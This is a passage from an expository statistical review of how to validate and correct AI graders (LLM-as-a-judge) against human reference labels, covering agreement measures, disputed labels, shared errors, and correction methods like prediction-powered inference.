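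The typical size of the differences suggests much the same. The root-mean-square difference from the consensus was 14.9 points for the system, compared with an expected $\sqrt{172 + 86} = 16.1$ points for a third expert. On the release decisions, however, the system agreed with the consensus less well than the experts agreed with each other (weighted kappa 0.215 versus 0.270).

Being about as accurate as one of these experts is a weak result. Giving every skill the average score of 72.4 would have produced a typical error of 13.0 points (the standard deviation of the consensus scores), which is less than the system's 14.9. The estimated PRMSE is about −0.6 for the system and −1.1 for a single expert. The system's scores contain some information, since they tend to rise with the consensus, but they are spread too widely to be good predictions as they stand.

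Some of the disagreement was systematic. On the 15 academic-writing skills the ICC was −0.567, so the system tended to give lower scores where the experts gave higher ones. Hou and colleagues explain that the system's rubric penalised cautious wording and regular paragraph structure as signs of AI writing, while the experts considered them good scientific style. Adding more experts would make their average score more precise but would not remove this conflict.

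### Human agreement as a yardstick

Hou and colleagues argue that a system can credibly replace a rater if it differs from the experts by no more than they differ from each other. Many validation studies use the same criterion because it does not require correct labels and partly accounts for noise.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used agreement between human annotators as the benchmark for a "Turing test" for judges. Three trained annotators and 54 language models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored them as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. A model was classed as "human-like" if its average kappa with the annotators was within one standard deviation of that figure, and "super-consistent" if it was above that range. Of the models that also passed a correlation test, 23 were human-like and four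 were super-consistent. The boundary between the groups is not very reliable because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators.

Han and colleagues are unsure whether super-consistency means greater reliability or an oversimplified view of the answers. If the annotators' errors are random, a perfect grader should be super-consistent. Two raters with a reliability of 0.80 have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, but a perfect grader has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.80} \approx 0.89$ with each of them, because only one of the two sets of scores contains random error. We would expect a human-like score from a grader whose errors are about as large as a person's.

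Agreement between human raters also becomes an easier standard to meet as the raters get worse. In one of Uto's simulations, raters had errors with a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the weighted kappa between them was 0.68. Against the average of two raters, a grader as noisy as one rater would reach 0.75, and a perfect grader would reach about 0.90. An AI grader that reached 0.72 would therefore exceed the human agreement of 0.68 while being less accurate than a single rater, who would reach 0.75.

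*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a more formal version, designed to justify replacing human annotators with a model. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and measures whether the model or the omitted annotator is closer to the remaining ones. Because the model is cheaper, it may fall short of the omitted annotator by a set margin. It passes if it does significantly better than that margin requires against at least half of the annotators. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

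Calderon and colleagues also prove that the optimal grader under their test always returns the annotators' mean for numerical scores and their majority vote for categories. If two of three annotators make the same mistake, the optimal grader repeats it, and a grader that gives the correct label does worse on that item. This follows because they assume that no correct labels are available.

In a successor test from November 2026, the standard a model must meet depends on how much the human raters agree. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, replace one of three human ratings on each item with the model's and test whether agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, falls by more than 10% of the human disagreement. This margin is 0.01 when the human alpha is 0.90 but 0.08 when it is 0.20. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when the human alpha was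 above 0.1, but it sometimes passed below that level. They recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2, and they state that it evaluates whether a model can replace a human rater, not whether the annotations contain a useful signal.

There is some evidence that models that pass such a test also tend to be accurate. One of their 20 datasets, a collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10H, has correct labels as well as human ones, and a typical annotator was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. People's mistakes in recognising a cat or a lorry are mostly scattered, so the majority label is nearly always right. Agreement with raters is much weaker evidence of accuracy when they share a mistaken view.

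Good agreement can hide a bias that depends on the answer, even when rater errors are independent. Kishore's simulated data contained a length effect, yet the AI graders' combined scores correlated at 0.88 with the average score of three human raters and met every conventional criterion for agreement.

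## Reference labels that are disputed or share the grader's errors

Collecting more ratings of each answer reduces the random error in the labels. It cannot supply a correct score where none exists or remove a mistake that the raters and the AI grader share.

### Answers with more than one defensible score

According to ISO, trueness is of interest when we can conceive of a true value for the property. The lead content of a water sample has a true value, but the toxicity of a comment may not. If the rubric doesn't mention quoted insults, two careful raters can disagree about whether a comment that quotes one is toxic without either making a mistake.

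*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition rating indeterminacy. The usual way of making gold labels hides it, because researchers make each rater choose a single option (forced choice) and then combine the choices, often by majority vote. Under majority vote, a 3 to 2 split and a 5 to 0 vote produce the same label.

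Forcing raters to choose one label hides which of them would have accepted either, so the majority label depends partly on how people choose when they have no clear preference. Suppose 100 people read a comment. Thirty think "toxic" is the only reasonable verdict, 30 think the same of "not toxic", and 40 would accept either. If a quarter of those 40 choose "toxic", the comment is labelled "not toxic" by 60 votes to 40. If three quarters do, it is labelled "toxic" by 60 votes to 40, even though nobody reads the comment differently.

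An earlier draft of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), writes this as

$$\mathbf{o} = \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{E}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ gives the share of raters who hold each *response set*, meaning all the options a rater considers reasonable. The matrix $\mathbf{E}$ describes lapses of attention, $\mathbf{F}$ describes how raters with several acceptable options pick one, and $\mathbf{o}$ is the resulting distribution of forced choices. The draft proves that even without lapses, $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ can be recovered from $\mathbf{o}$ only if the task offers a separate option for every response set. In the example, a 40–60 split could also come from 40 people who are sure the comment is toxic and 60 who are sure it isn't. Adding a thousand raters would measure the 40% more precisely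 but could not distinguish the two cases. A "maybe" option would distinguish them if raters were instructed to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

When both verdicts are reasonable, an AI grader also has to choose one, and it may tend toward the opposite verdict from most people. For example, the same comments could be ambiguous to people and the grader, but the grader could label them toxic while most people label them harmless. It would then disagree with the majority label on all of them. In the draft's simulations, agreement with majority labels became an unreliable way to choose a grader when people and graders tended toward opposite verdicts.

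The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In it, the grader selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. In one example, the best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice. The draft's smaller test on toxic comments used assumed human response sets because existing data contain only forced choices. In that test, the usual method picked the best of the five models when the assumed effect of forced choice was weak, and went wrong only when the effect was stronger.

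More ratings help with the random part of the problem. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of grader more than any other change they tried. But one rating was as good as three when the task had an option for every response set, so rewriting the question could save two thirds of the rating budget.

Even with full information about the raters, the best grader depends on the performance measure. Suppose 55% of raters call a comment toxic. One grader calls it toxic on every run, and another does so on 49% of runs. The first grader's most frequent verdict matches the majority label, and the second's does not. But the second grader's rate is a better estimate of how people would vote, since it is off by 6 percentage points and the first grader's is off by 45. The draft proves that any two performance measures will rank some pair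 of graders in opposite orders unless one measure is an increasing function of the other.

### Disagreement about priorities

A clearer rubric would settle some disputes, but people and models that agree about an answer's qualities can still weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of responses from 17 public datasets, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two models preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on which response had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of the comparisons analysed. In one pair, about home workouts, 19 models split 8 to 11 on which response was better. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 whose verdicts did not change with the order of the responses found A more insightful.

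Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them. Agreement was 57.6% overall and 92.8% on attributes. Twenty-one pairs are too few to say how common the pattern is among people.

Graders also disagree fairly often about things other than taste. The 85.9% agreement figure excludes two models with severe position bias and any comparison in which a model changed its verdict when the order changed. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. When the models chose different winners, they agreed about the correctness of the final answer in only 66.0% of comparisons and about factual accuracy in only 64.2%. At least one model must be wrong in many of these disputes.

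### Defining the score by consensus

When labels are disputed, one option is to stop looking for a true score behind them and use one of the last two of ISO's routes to an accepted reference value, a consensus or a population mean. An essay's score is then defined as the average mark that a particular group of examiners would give it, which exists however much they disagree. This definition suits a grader that only has to predict the marks those examiners would give.

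When the reference label is the average mark of a named population of raters, a grader can be shown to be true only to that population. No rater in the population may agree with the average. If half the examiners value originality and would give an essay 80, and the other half value structure and would give it 60, the average is 70. A grader that gives the essay 70 has no bias against this reference, but it differs by 10 marks from every examiner. Recruiting more examiners would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

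The definition also includes the question raters are asked and the rule for combining their answers. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 raters chose "toxic" and 60 chose "not toxic", but 70 considered "toxic" a reasonable verdict. The comment is "not toxic" if the rule requires at least half of raters to choose "toxic", but "toxic" if it requires at least half to consider that verdict reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy decision. A study that reports a bias therefore has to state the question and the rule as well as whose ratings it used.

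Public reference datasets use the same name for different quantities. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred response tends to be the wordier one in the Nectar dataset and the less wordy one in PPE Best-of-K. A grader that matched Nectar's labels would probably look biased when compared with PPE Best-of-K's. The researchers also kept the models' verdicts on individual attributes fixed and learned new weights for those attributes from each dataset's labels. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. Part of the gain comes from one dataset with very predictable labels, but the gain still averages 4.0 points across the other 16. Some of the apparent grading error was therefore a difference in how the graders and the labels weighted the attributes.

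Some of the labels in that collection record the preferences of AI models rather than people. A grader can also have high trueness against those labels, but few users would want a grader that reproduces AI models' preferences.

The definition also makes any mistake shared by the whole population part of the correct score. If every examiner overrates fluent nonsense, a high score for it counts as correct. That may be tolerable when measuring popularity, but not when judging whether a response recommends a safe dose of a drug, because the dose's safety doesn't depend on what raters believe.

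### When the grader and the labels make the same mistakes

Where a correct answer does exist, errors in the labels are easiest to follow with pass/fail verdicts. Let the grader be wrong on a share $e_G$ of the answers and the labels on a share $e_L$, and let both be wrong on a share $s$. With only two possible verdicts, they agree when both are right and when both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e_G - e_L + 2s$$

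If a grader and the reference labels each mark answers as correct or incorrect with 95% accuracy, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of the answers and they agree on 90.5%. If they are wrong on exactly the same answers, they agree on 100%, though each is still 95% accurate.

Agreement alone can't show how accurate the grader or the labels are. If each were 98% accurate and their errors were independent, we would expect them to agree on about 96% of answers. We would see the same agreement if each were 95% accurate and both were wrong on the same 3% of answers.

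Choosing graders by their agreement with the labels can favour the ones that share the labels' mistakes. In this invented comparison, the labels are wrong on 5% of the answers:

| Grader | True error rate | Both grader and label wrong | Error rate measured against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent errors | 8% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| B, independent errors | 10% | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| C, repeats every label error | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

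Grader C looks more than twice as good as Grader A but makes more mistakes. Label errors that are independent of the grader's errors make it look worse than it is, but errors that the labels and the grader share can make it look better.

With numerical scores, an error shared by the grader and the raters cancels out of the differences between their scores. Suppose human raters and an AI grader are impressed by fluent prose and misjudge each essay by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 3 marks. Each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 mark. The difference between the grader and one rater contains only the independent errors, so the limits of agreement are about ±2.8 marks. The grader's actual errors have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9+1}$, or 3.2 marks, and 95% of them lie within ±6.2. Averaging the labels of many raters would narrow the limits to ±2.0,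 making the grader look even more accurate. Methods that estimate label noise from repeat ratings also miss the shared error, because they treat it as part of the true score.

Surface cues are a likely cause of errors that the grader and the reference labels share. Chen and colleagues' surface-feature predictor matched about two thirds of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a grader could agree with people fairly often without assessing content. Maia Polo and colleagues found that people and AI graders respond differently to length. Comparing the grader's labels with human labels reveals such a difference, but it would not reveal a shared preference for confident prose.

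AI-assisted labelling can produce shared errors more directly. If raters see the AI's verdict first, some will accept a mistake they would not have made alone. Checking labels against the AI afterwards is safer, but it finds only the label errors that the AI doesn't share. Suppose the grader and the labels are each wrong on 5% of answers, and both are wrong on 2%. They disagree on 6%. An expert who re-examines only those disagreements, and resolves every one correctly, reduces the errors in the labels from 5% to 2%. The grader shares all the remaining errors, so its measured error rate is now 3%, although its true rate is still 5%. The labels are more accurate but no longer give a fair test of this grader. AlGhamdi revised exam grades in a similar way, after comparing them with the AI's.

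Measuring shared errors requires a third source that is known to be right, or at least more accurate than both the grader and the reference labels. Ba and colleagues used the MMLU answer key, and the majority of their 17-model panel was wrong on 23% of the items. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have failed that often only if each model was wrong about 41% of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers. Unless the models were that inaccurate or the answer key has many errors, the models mostly failed on the same items. Labels from such a panel would make a similar model look more accurate than it is.

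Tang and Qu's AI filter, which comes closer to a real labelling process, likewise tended to raise false alarms on the grammar questions that other models got wrong. Both cases concern errors that AI models share with each other. Evidence of errors that AI graders share with human experts is harder to obtain, because the experts are usually the best reference available.

### Estimating accuracy without correct labels

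Epidemiologists often have to evaluate a diagnostic test without an error-free reference. They use latent class models, which treat the patient's true condition as unknown and estimate it together with the tests' error rates. The same approach works for pass/fail grading under certain assumptions, which a simple version of the model makes clear.

Suppose three raters judge the same answers, and rater $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, whether the answer deserves a pass or a fail. If their errors are independent, raters $i$ and $j$ agree with probability $A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$, which rearranges to

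$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Three raters give three such equations with three unknowns. If each rater is right more often than wrong, the solution for rater 1 is

$$2a_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}$$

For example, if two people agree with each other on 90.5% of the answers and an AI grader agrees with each of them on 81.5%, the formula gives $\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.63 / 0.81} = 0.7$ without using any correct answers, so the grader is 85% accurate.

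Now suppose that 5% of answers contain a trap that deceives both the people and the grader, while the other 95% behave as before. The people agree with each other on 91.0% of answers and with the grader on 82.4%. The formula estimates the grader's accuracy at 85.8%, slightly higher than before, but the true figure has fallen to 80.8%. Three equations with three unknowns fit these agreement rates perfectly, so checking the fit does not reveal the error. Recruiting more people would not help if the trap deceived them too.

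An analyst can add a term for shared errors, but the three agreement rates cannot determine its size. Trying several values is still useful. Here the grader's accuracy would be 85.8% if there were no traps and 80.8% if traps made up 5% of the answers. Reporting this range is more informative than reporting only the first figure.

Graders usually have different false-accept and false-reject rates, which adds unknowns. If a grader and one person each judge a set of answers, the resulting two-by-two table gives three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of right answers and two error rates for each rater. Adding a second set with a different share of right answers gives six proportions and six unknowns. This works only if each rater's error rates are the same in both sets, which was far from true of the judge that checked recommendations against catalogues. Adding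 a third rater to a single set gives seven proportions and seven unknowns, but the raters' errors must still be independent among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

Ranking two systems requires less knowledge of a grader's errors than estimating the systems' accuracy. If a pass/fail grader has the same false-pass rate and the same false-fail rate for both systems, and the two rates add up to less than 1, the better system still has the higher expected pass rate, so the analyst can rank the systems without knowing either rate.

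That guarantee disappears with three or more score levels. Suppose a grader scores answers from two systems as 0, 1 or 2:

| System | Observed shares of 0, 1 and 2 | Observed average | True average if the grader gives 0 to a quarter of answers that deserve 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B | 50%, 10%, 40% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

System B is better if the grader never errs, but System A is better if the grader marks down a quarter of the middling answers and makes no other mistakes, because System A produces many more middling answers. The observed scores are identical in both cases, so even when both systems are treated the same way, we can't tell which is better without outside knowledge of the grader's errors.

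### Answers with a score known by construction

Constructed answers, like the ones Zhu assembled from checklist claims, avoid these assumptions because their scores come from how they were built. They can also show how often the AI grader and human examiners make the same mistakes. An experimenter could have the grader and examiners who don't know the key mark the same constructed answers. If the grader and the examiners each made 20 mistakes on 400 pass/fail items, and the mistakes were independent, we would expect both to get about one item wrong in common. Ten such items would be strong evidence that agreement with these examiners overstates the grader's accuracy.

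The main weakness of constructed answers is that someone has to decide what goes into them. Each claim in Zhu's answers was either present as a complete sentence or absent, but students also make points partially. For example, an answer that mentions the refrigerant losing pressure before it reaches the cold compartment partly makes the point about the expansion valve, and examiners could reasonably disagree about the credit. Constructed answers with an exact key have to leave such cases out, so they test the grader only on answers whose credit is not in dispute.

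A test that includes only plainly absent claims can underestimate the false-accept rate. Suppose a grader wrongly credits 10% of claims that are plainly absent and 40% of claims that an answer hints at but doesn't deserve credit for. If real students' missing claims are split equally between the two kinds, the false-accept rate is 25%, but a test with only plain absences would give 10%.

Constructing a test answer does not always settle its correct score either. Chen and colleagues' annotators, for example, disagreed about padded answers. A writer can confidently add an arithmetic slip or leave out a fact, but nobody has a comparable procedure for making an argument exactly three marks less persuasive. The only reference for persuasiveness may be the judgments of a population of readers.

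## Correcting AI grades with a labelled sample

Evaluators who trust their reference labels can use them to correct an AI grader's results as well as to test the grader. People label a small sample of the answers, and the grader scores every answer. Evaluators then use the differences between the labels and the grader's scores on the sample to adjust the grader's overall result.

### Subtracting the mean difference

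Suppose a school has 5,100 essays. Examiners mark 100 of them, chosen at random, and the AI grader's scores on those 100 average 2 marks higher than the examiners' scores. If the grader's average on the other 5,000 is 68, the corrected average is 66.

Subtracting the mean difference of 2 marks does little for any single essay. If the differences have a standard deviation of 5 marks, the limits of agreement shift from −7.8 and +11.8 to −9.8 and +9.8 but stay just as far apart. A grade that was 7 marks too high is now 5 too high, but one that was 3 too low is now 5 too low. The correction is therefore enough for a benchmark publisher who reports only averages, but mostly doesn't help a student near the pass mark.

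The general form is called prediction-powered inference, a name that dates from 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, trace an equivalent method back to 2018. If the grader gives scores $X$ to $N$ unlabelled answers and to $n$ answers with labels $Y$, the estimate of the average label is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (X_j - Y_j)$$

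and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X - Y)}{n}$$

The second term contains the square of the standard deviation used to calculate the Bland–Altman limits. In the example, if the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 12, the variance is 0.03 + 0.25 and the standard error is 0.53 marks. If the examiners' marks have the same standard deviation, the 100 essays they marked would alone give a standard error of 1.2 marks, and they would have to mark about 520 essays to reach 0.53 without the grader.

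The method helps only if the differences vary less than the labels do. In *MedSkillAudit* they varied more, so subtracting the mean difference from a large batch of that system's scores would give a less precise average than ignoring the system altogether. A tuned version avoids this by giving the grader a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{X}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{X}_{\text{labelled}})$$

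With $\lambda = 1$ this is the subtraction above, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the average of the labels alone. At the best value of $\lambda$, the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the labels. This is never larger than the variance of the labels alone. *MedSkillAudit*'s ICC of 0.449 suggests a correlation of about 0.45, so the system's scores would be worth about a quarter more labels.

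Both versions need a random sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that evaluators commonly label whatever answers are convenient and rarely justify how many they label. If examiners label only borderline scripts, the mean difference they find may be wrong for the rest.

### Correcting a pass rate

For pass/fail verdicts the mean difference depends on the share of right answers, so a subtraction that suits one batch can be wrong for the next. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $\hat{p}$ be the observed pass rate, $q_1$ the grader's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails). The corrected pass rate is

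$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of answers, this gives $0.30/0.60 = 0.50$, so half the answers are right. The grader's mistakes account for the extra ten percentage points.

Small errors in the two rates can change the corrected result substantially. The same observed rate would give a corrected result of 0.54 if the specificity were 0.75, and 0.45 if it were 0.65. An error of 0.05 is ordinary, because a specificity of 0.7 estimated from 100 wrong answers has a standard error of 0.046.

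The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by $J$ magnifies sampling errors and can produce impossible results. Here, an observed rate of 0.25 would give −0.08, which Lee and colleagues would replace with 0.

Their confidence interval allows for uncertainty in all three estimates. With $N$ unlabelled answers, $m_1$ labelled right answers and $m_0$ labelled wrong ones, and leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

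$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

With 1,000 unlabelled answers and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the estimate in the example has a standard error of 0.052 and a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.60.

Lee and colleagues tested the intervals in simulations with these error rates and 21 different true pass rates. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where the grader's bias was close to zero. The researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge Chatbot Arena comparisons for six models, with a tenth of the human votes as the labelled sample. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

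The 200 labels in the example could also give a direct estimate of the pass rate, which is useful for comparison. The table assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample and that half of them are right.

| Method | 95% interval around 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 200 labels, no AI grader | ±0.07 |
| Subtracting the mean difference | ±0.07 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.06 |
| Pass-rate correction | ±0.10 |

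The pass-rate correction does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, not to estimate the pass rate directly. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, it improves on the labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough. A grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both when half the answers are right, and at least 93% when 90% are right. According to Lee and colleagues' 2026 ICML poster, none of the graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

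*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that the subtraction is more precise than the pass-rate correction in large samples for any imperfect grader that is better than chance, and that the tuned version is the most precise of the three. The paper also compares the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and 41 to 49 labels per comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the tuned version and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for the pass-rate correction. The usual formula would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from the labels alone, so these graders seem to have added no precision.

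### Using old labels for new answers

The one real advantage of the pass-rate correction appears when the labelled and new answers differ in quality. Suppose evaluators labelled a batch in which 75% of the answers were right, and the grader's bias was zero because its two kinds of mistake cancelled out. In a later batch, only 50% are right, but the grader passes 60%. Subtracting the old bias leaves the estimate at 60%, while the pass-rate correction gives the true 50%. Lee and colleagues simulated shifts of this kind, and their correction was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased.

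In those simulations, the grader's error rates were the same in both batches. Real error rates can depend on which system wrote the answers, and the raw grades may then rank the worse system higher. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case. A grader answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its answers as the key. Models A and B both get the same 80 right, plus five more for Model A and ten more for Model B. Each extra right answer contradicts the key and is marked wrong, so Model A scores 95 and Model B, the better model, scores 90.

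Correcting both systems with the same error rates does not fix such a comparison, because it only divides the gap between the raw pass rates by $J$. As long as $J$ is positive, the corrected pass rates favour the same system as the raw ones. If that is the wrong system, the correction makes the error larger.

Fiedler found this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, published in May 2026. Two AI graders judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table gives the estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

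| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Pass-rate correction, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Pass-rate correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

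The graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers ($J$ of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). The shared results are almost exactly the raw gaps divided by Qwen's $J$. Only the tuned method with separate labels for each model got the sign right, but it made the lead about three times too large. This method should have no consistent error when the labelled sample is random, so the particular split of the questions may have caused the overestimate.

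Fiedler recommends checking $J$ for each system, and the difference in $J$ between systems, before sharing a correction. On mathematics questions these checks found no problem, since the intervals for the difference included zero. But the shared correction gave Qwen leads of 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded a tie, although the two models were practically tied. A check may find no difference only because it has too few labels.

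Leaving the scores uncorrected is no safer. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on raw AI scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk is greatest when agreement with people is almost perfect, probably because a small bias is easier to detect when the grader is less noisy. Suppose two writing tools are equally good, but a grader's bias towards the first tool's style adds one mark to its essays. With 500 essays per tool and a standard deviation of 5 marks, that false gap is more than three standard errors from zero.

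Corrections also go out of date. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) kept the grader fixed while the AI agents it graded changed versions. Applying a correction estimated on an old version to a new one increased the error in 59 of 60 comparisons on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. Under ISO's rule, an estimate of laboratory bias is valid only at the time and levels tested. That rule covers changes in the grader, but in this study the answers changed.

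Correction also works less well when the labelled sample covers different subject matter. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) adjusts a grader to predict how human ratings are distributed. The method's average error was 0.850 with labels from other benchmarks and 0.473 with labels from the same benchmark. Even labels from other benchmarks gave a lower error than the uncorrected grader. The experiment covered only seven benchmarks, all with five-category ratings.

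*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge the feedback from all 14. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so $J$ was below 0.25. A majority vote reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 models objected reduced it to 2.8%. A regression that estimated each grader's error rates from five human-labelled datasets, one for each of five models, reduced it to 1.2%.

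Those five datasets took about 200 hours of human work. People had labelled the feedback of only six models, so each correction based on five could be tested only on the remaining one, and always on the same 366 programs. The result is good evidence that a correction can carry over to a new model on a familiar task when people have labelled the feedback of several earlier models. It does not conflict with Fiedler's result, where the shared error rates came from a single model.

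An evaluator who has to reuse old error rates can at least allow for some change in them. If the sensitivity and specificity in the earlier example might each have changed by up to 0.05, an observed pass rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) formalizes this approach by setting limits on the grader's error rates and estimating the pass rate within those limits.

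### How many labels an AI grader can save

With unlimited AI scores, the tuned method makes an estimate from $n$ labels as precise as one from $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with pass/fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers, so in that case an AI grader can at best double the effective number of labels.

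The gain is usually smaller. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the grader is right about 90% of its answers. If half of the grader's mistakes are false passes and half are false fails, $\rho^2$ is 0.20, and 100 labels combined with the grader's verdicts give the same precision as 125 labels alone. If all of the mistakes are false fails, they give the same precision as 180. A grader that passes every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would not improve the estimate.

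In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain with pass/fail verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing the verdicts with the grader's probabilities increased the gain slightly, to just above two for a model about five points less accurate than the grader, but not for models near or above the grader's level.

The proof does not depend on the models of 2024, so the limit still applies wherever its conditions hold. The main case is a new model that is at least as good at the task as its grader is at judging it. Better graders don't remove the limit if the models they judge improve as well. Arawjo's rule of thumb from September 2026 is that a grader is worth using when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By the formula, 100 labels are worth at most 167 when $\rho^2$ is 0.4 and at most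 125 when it is 0.2.

Much grading falls outside the conditions. Judging may be far easier than answering, for example when the grader has a model solution, or the answers may come from students or weaker models. AlGhamdi's correlation of 0.97 would make each label worth about 17, although the revised grades probably inflate that correlation. GPT-5's agreement with reviewers of research articles (0.69) would make each label worth about 1.9. Evaluators can also choose which answers to label instead of sampling at random. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) saved 15% to 28% of expert labels this way, which is too little to reduce hundreds of labels to dozens.

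### Errors in the labels used for correction

These methods all move the AI grader's average towards the average of the labels. If the examiners are 3 marks too generous and the grader is unbiased, the mean difference (grader minus examiners) is −3, and subtracting it adds 3 marks to a correct average. More labels would make the corrected average more precise, but it would still be 3 marks too high. The correction also doesn't remove mistakes that the grader and the examiners share.

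Random errors in numerical labels increase $\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)$ but average out, whereas random errors in pass/fail labels bias the estimated sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the true values are again 0.9 and 0.7, half of the labelled answers are right, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The estimates will then be about 0.87 and 0.67. In a new batch where 90% of the answers are right, the grader passes 84%, and the correction gives $0.51/0.54$, or 94%. Exact labels would have given 90%.

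Research on these methods mostly assumes that the reference labels are correct. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) treats expert labels as the truth and leaves noisy ones to future work. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements instead. One of its tests used labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 on 1,412 complaints by Chinese citizens. Models like these may well make the same mistakes as each other.

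### What to report and when to validate again

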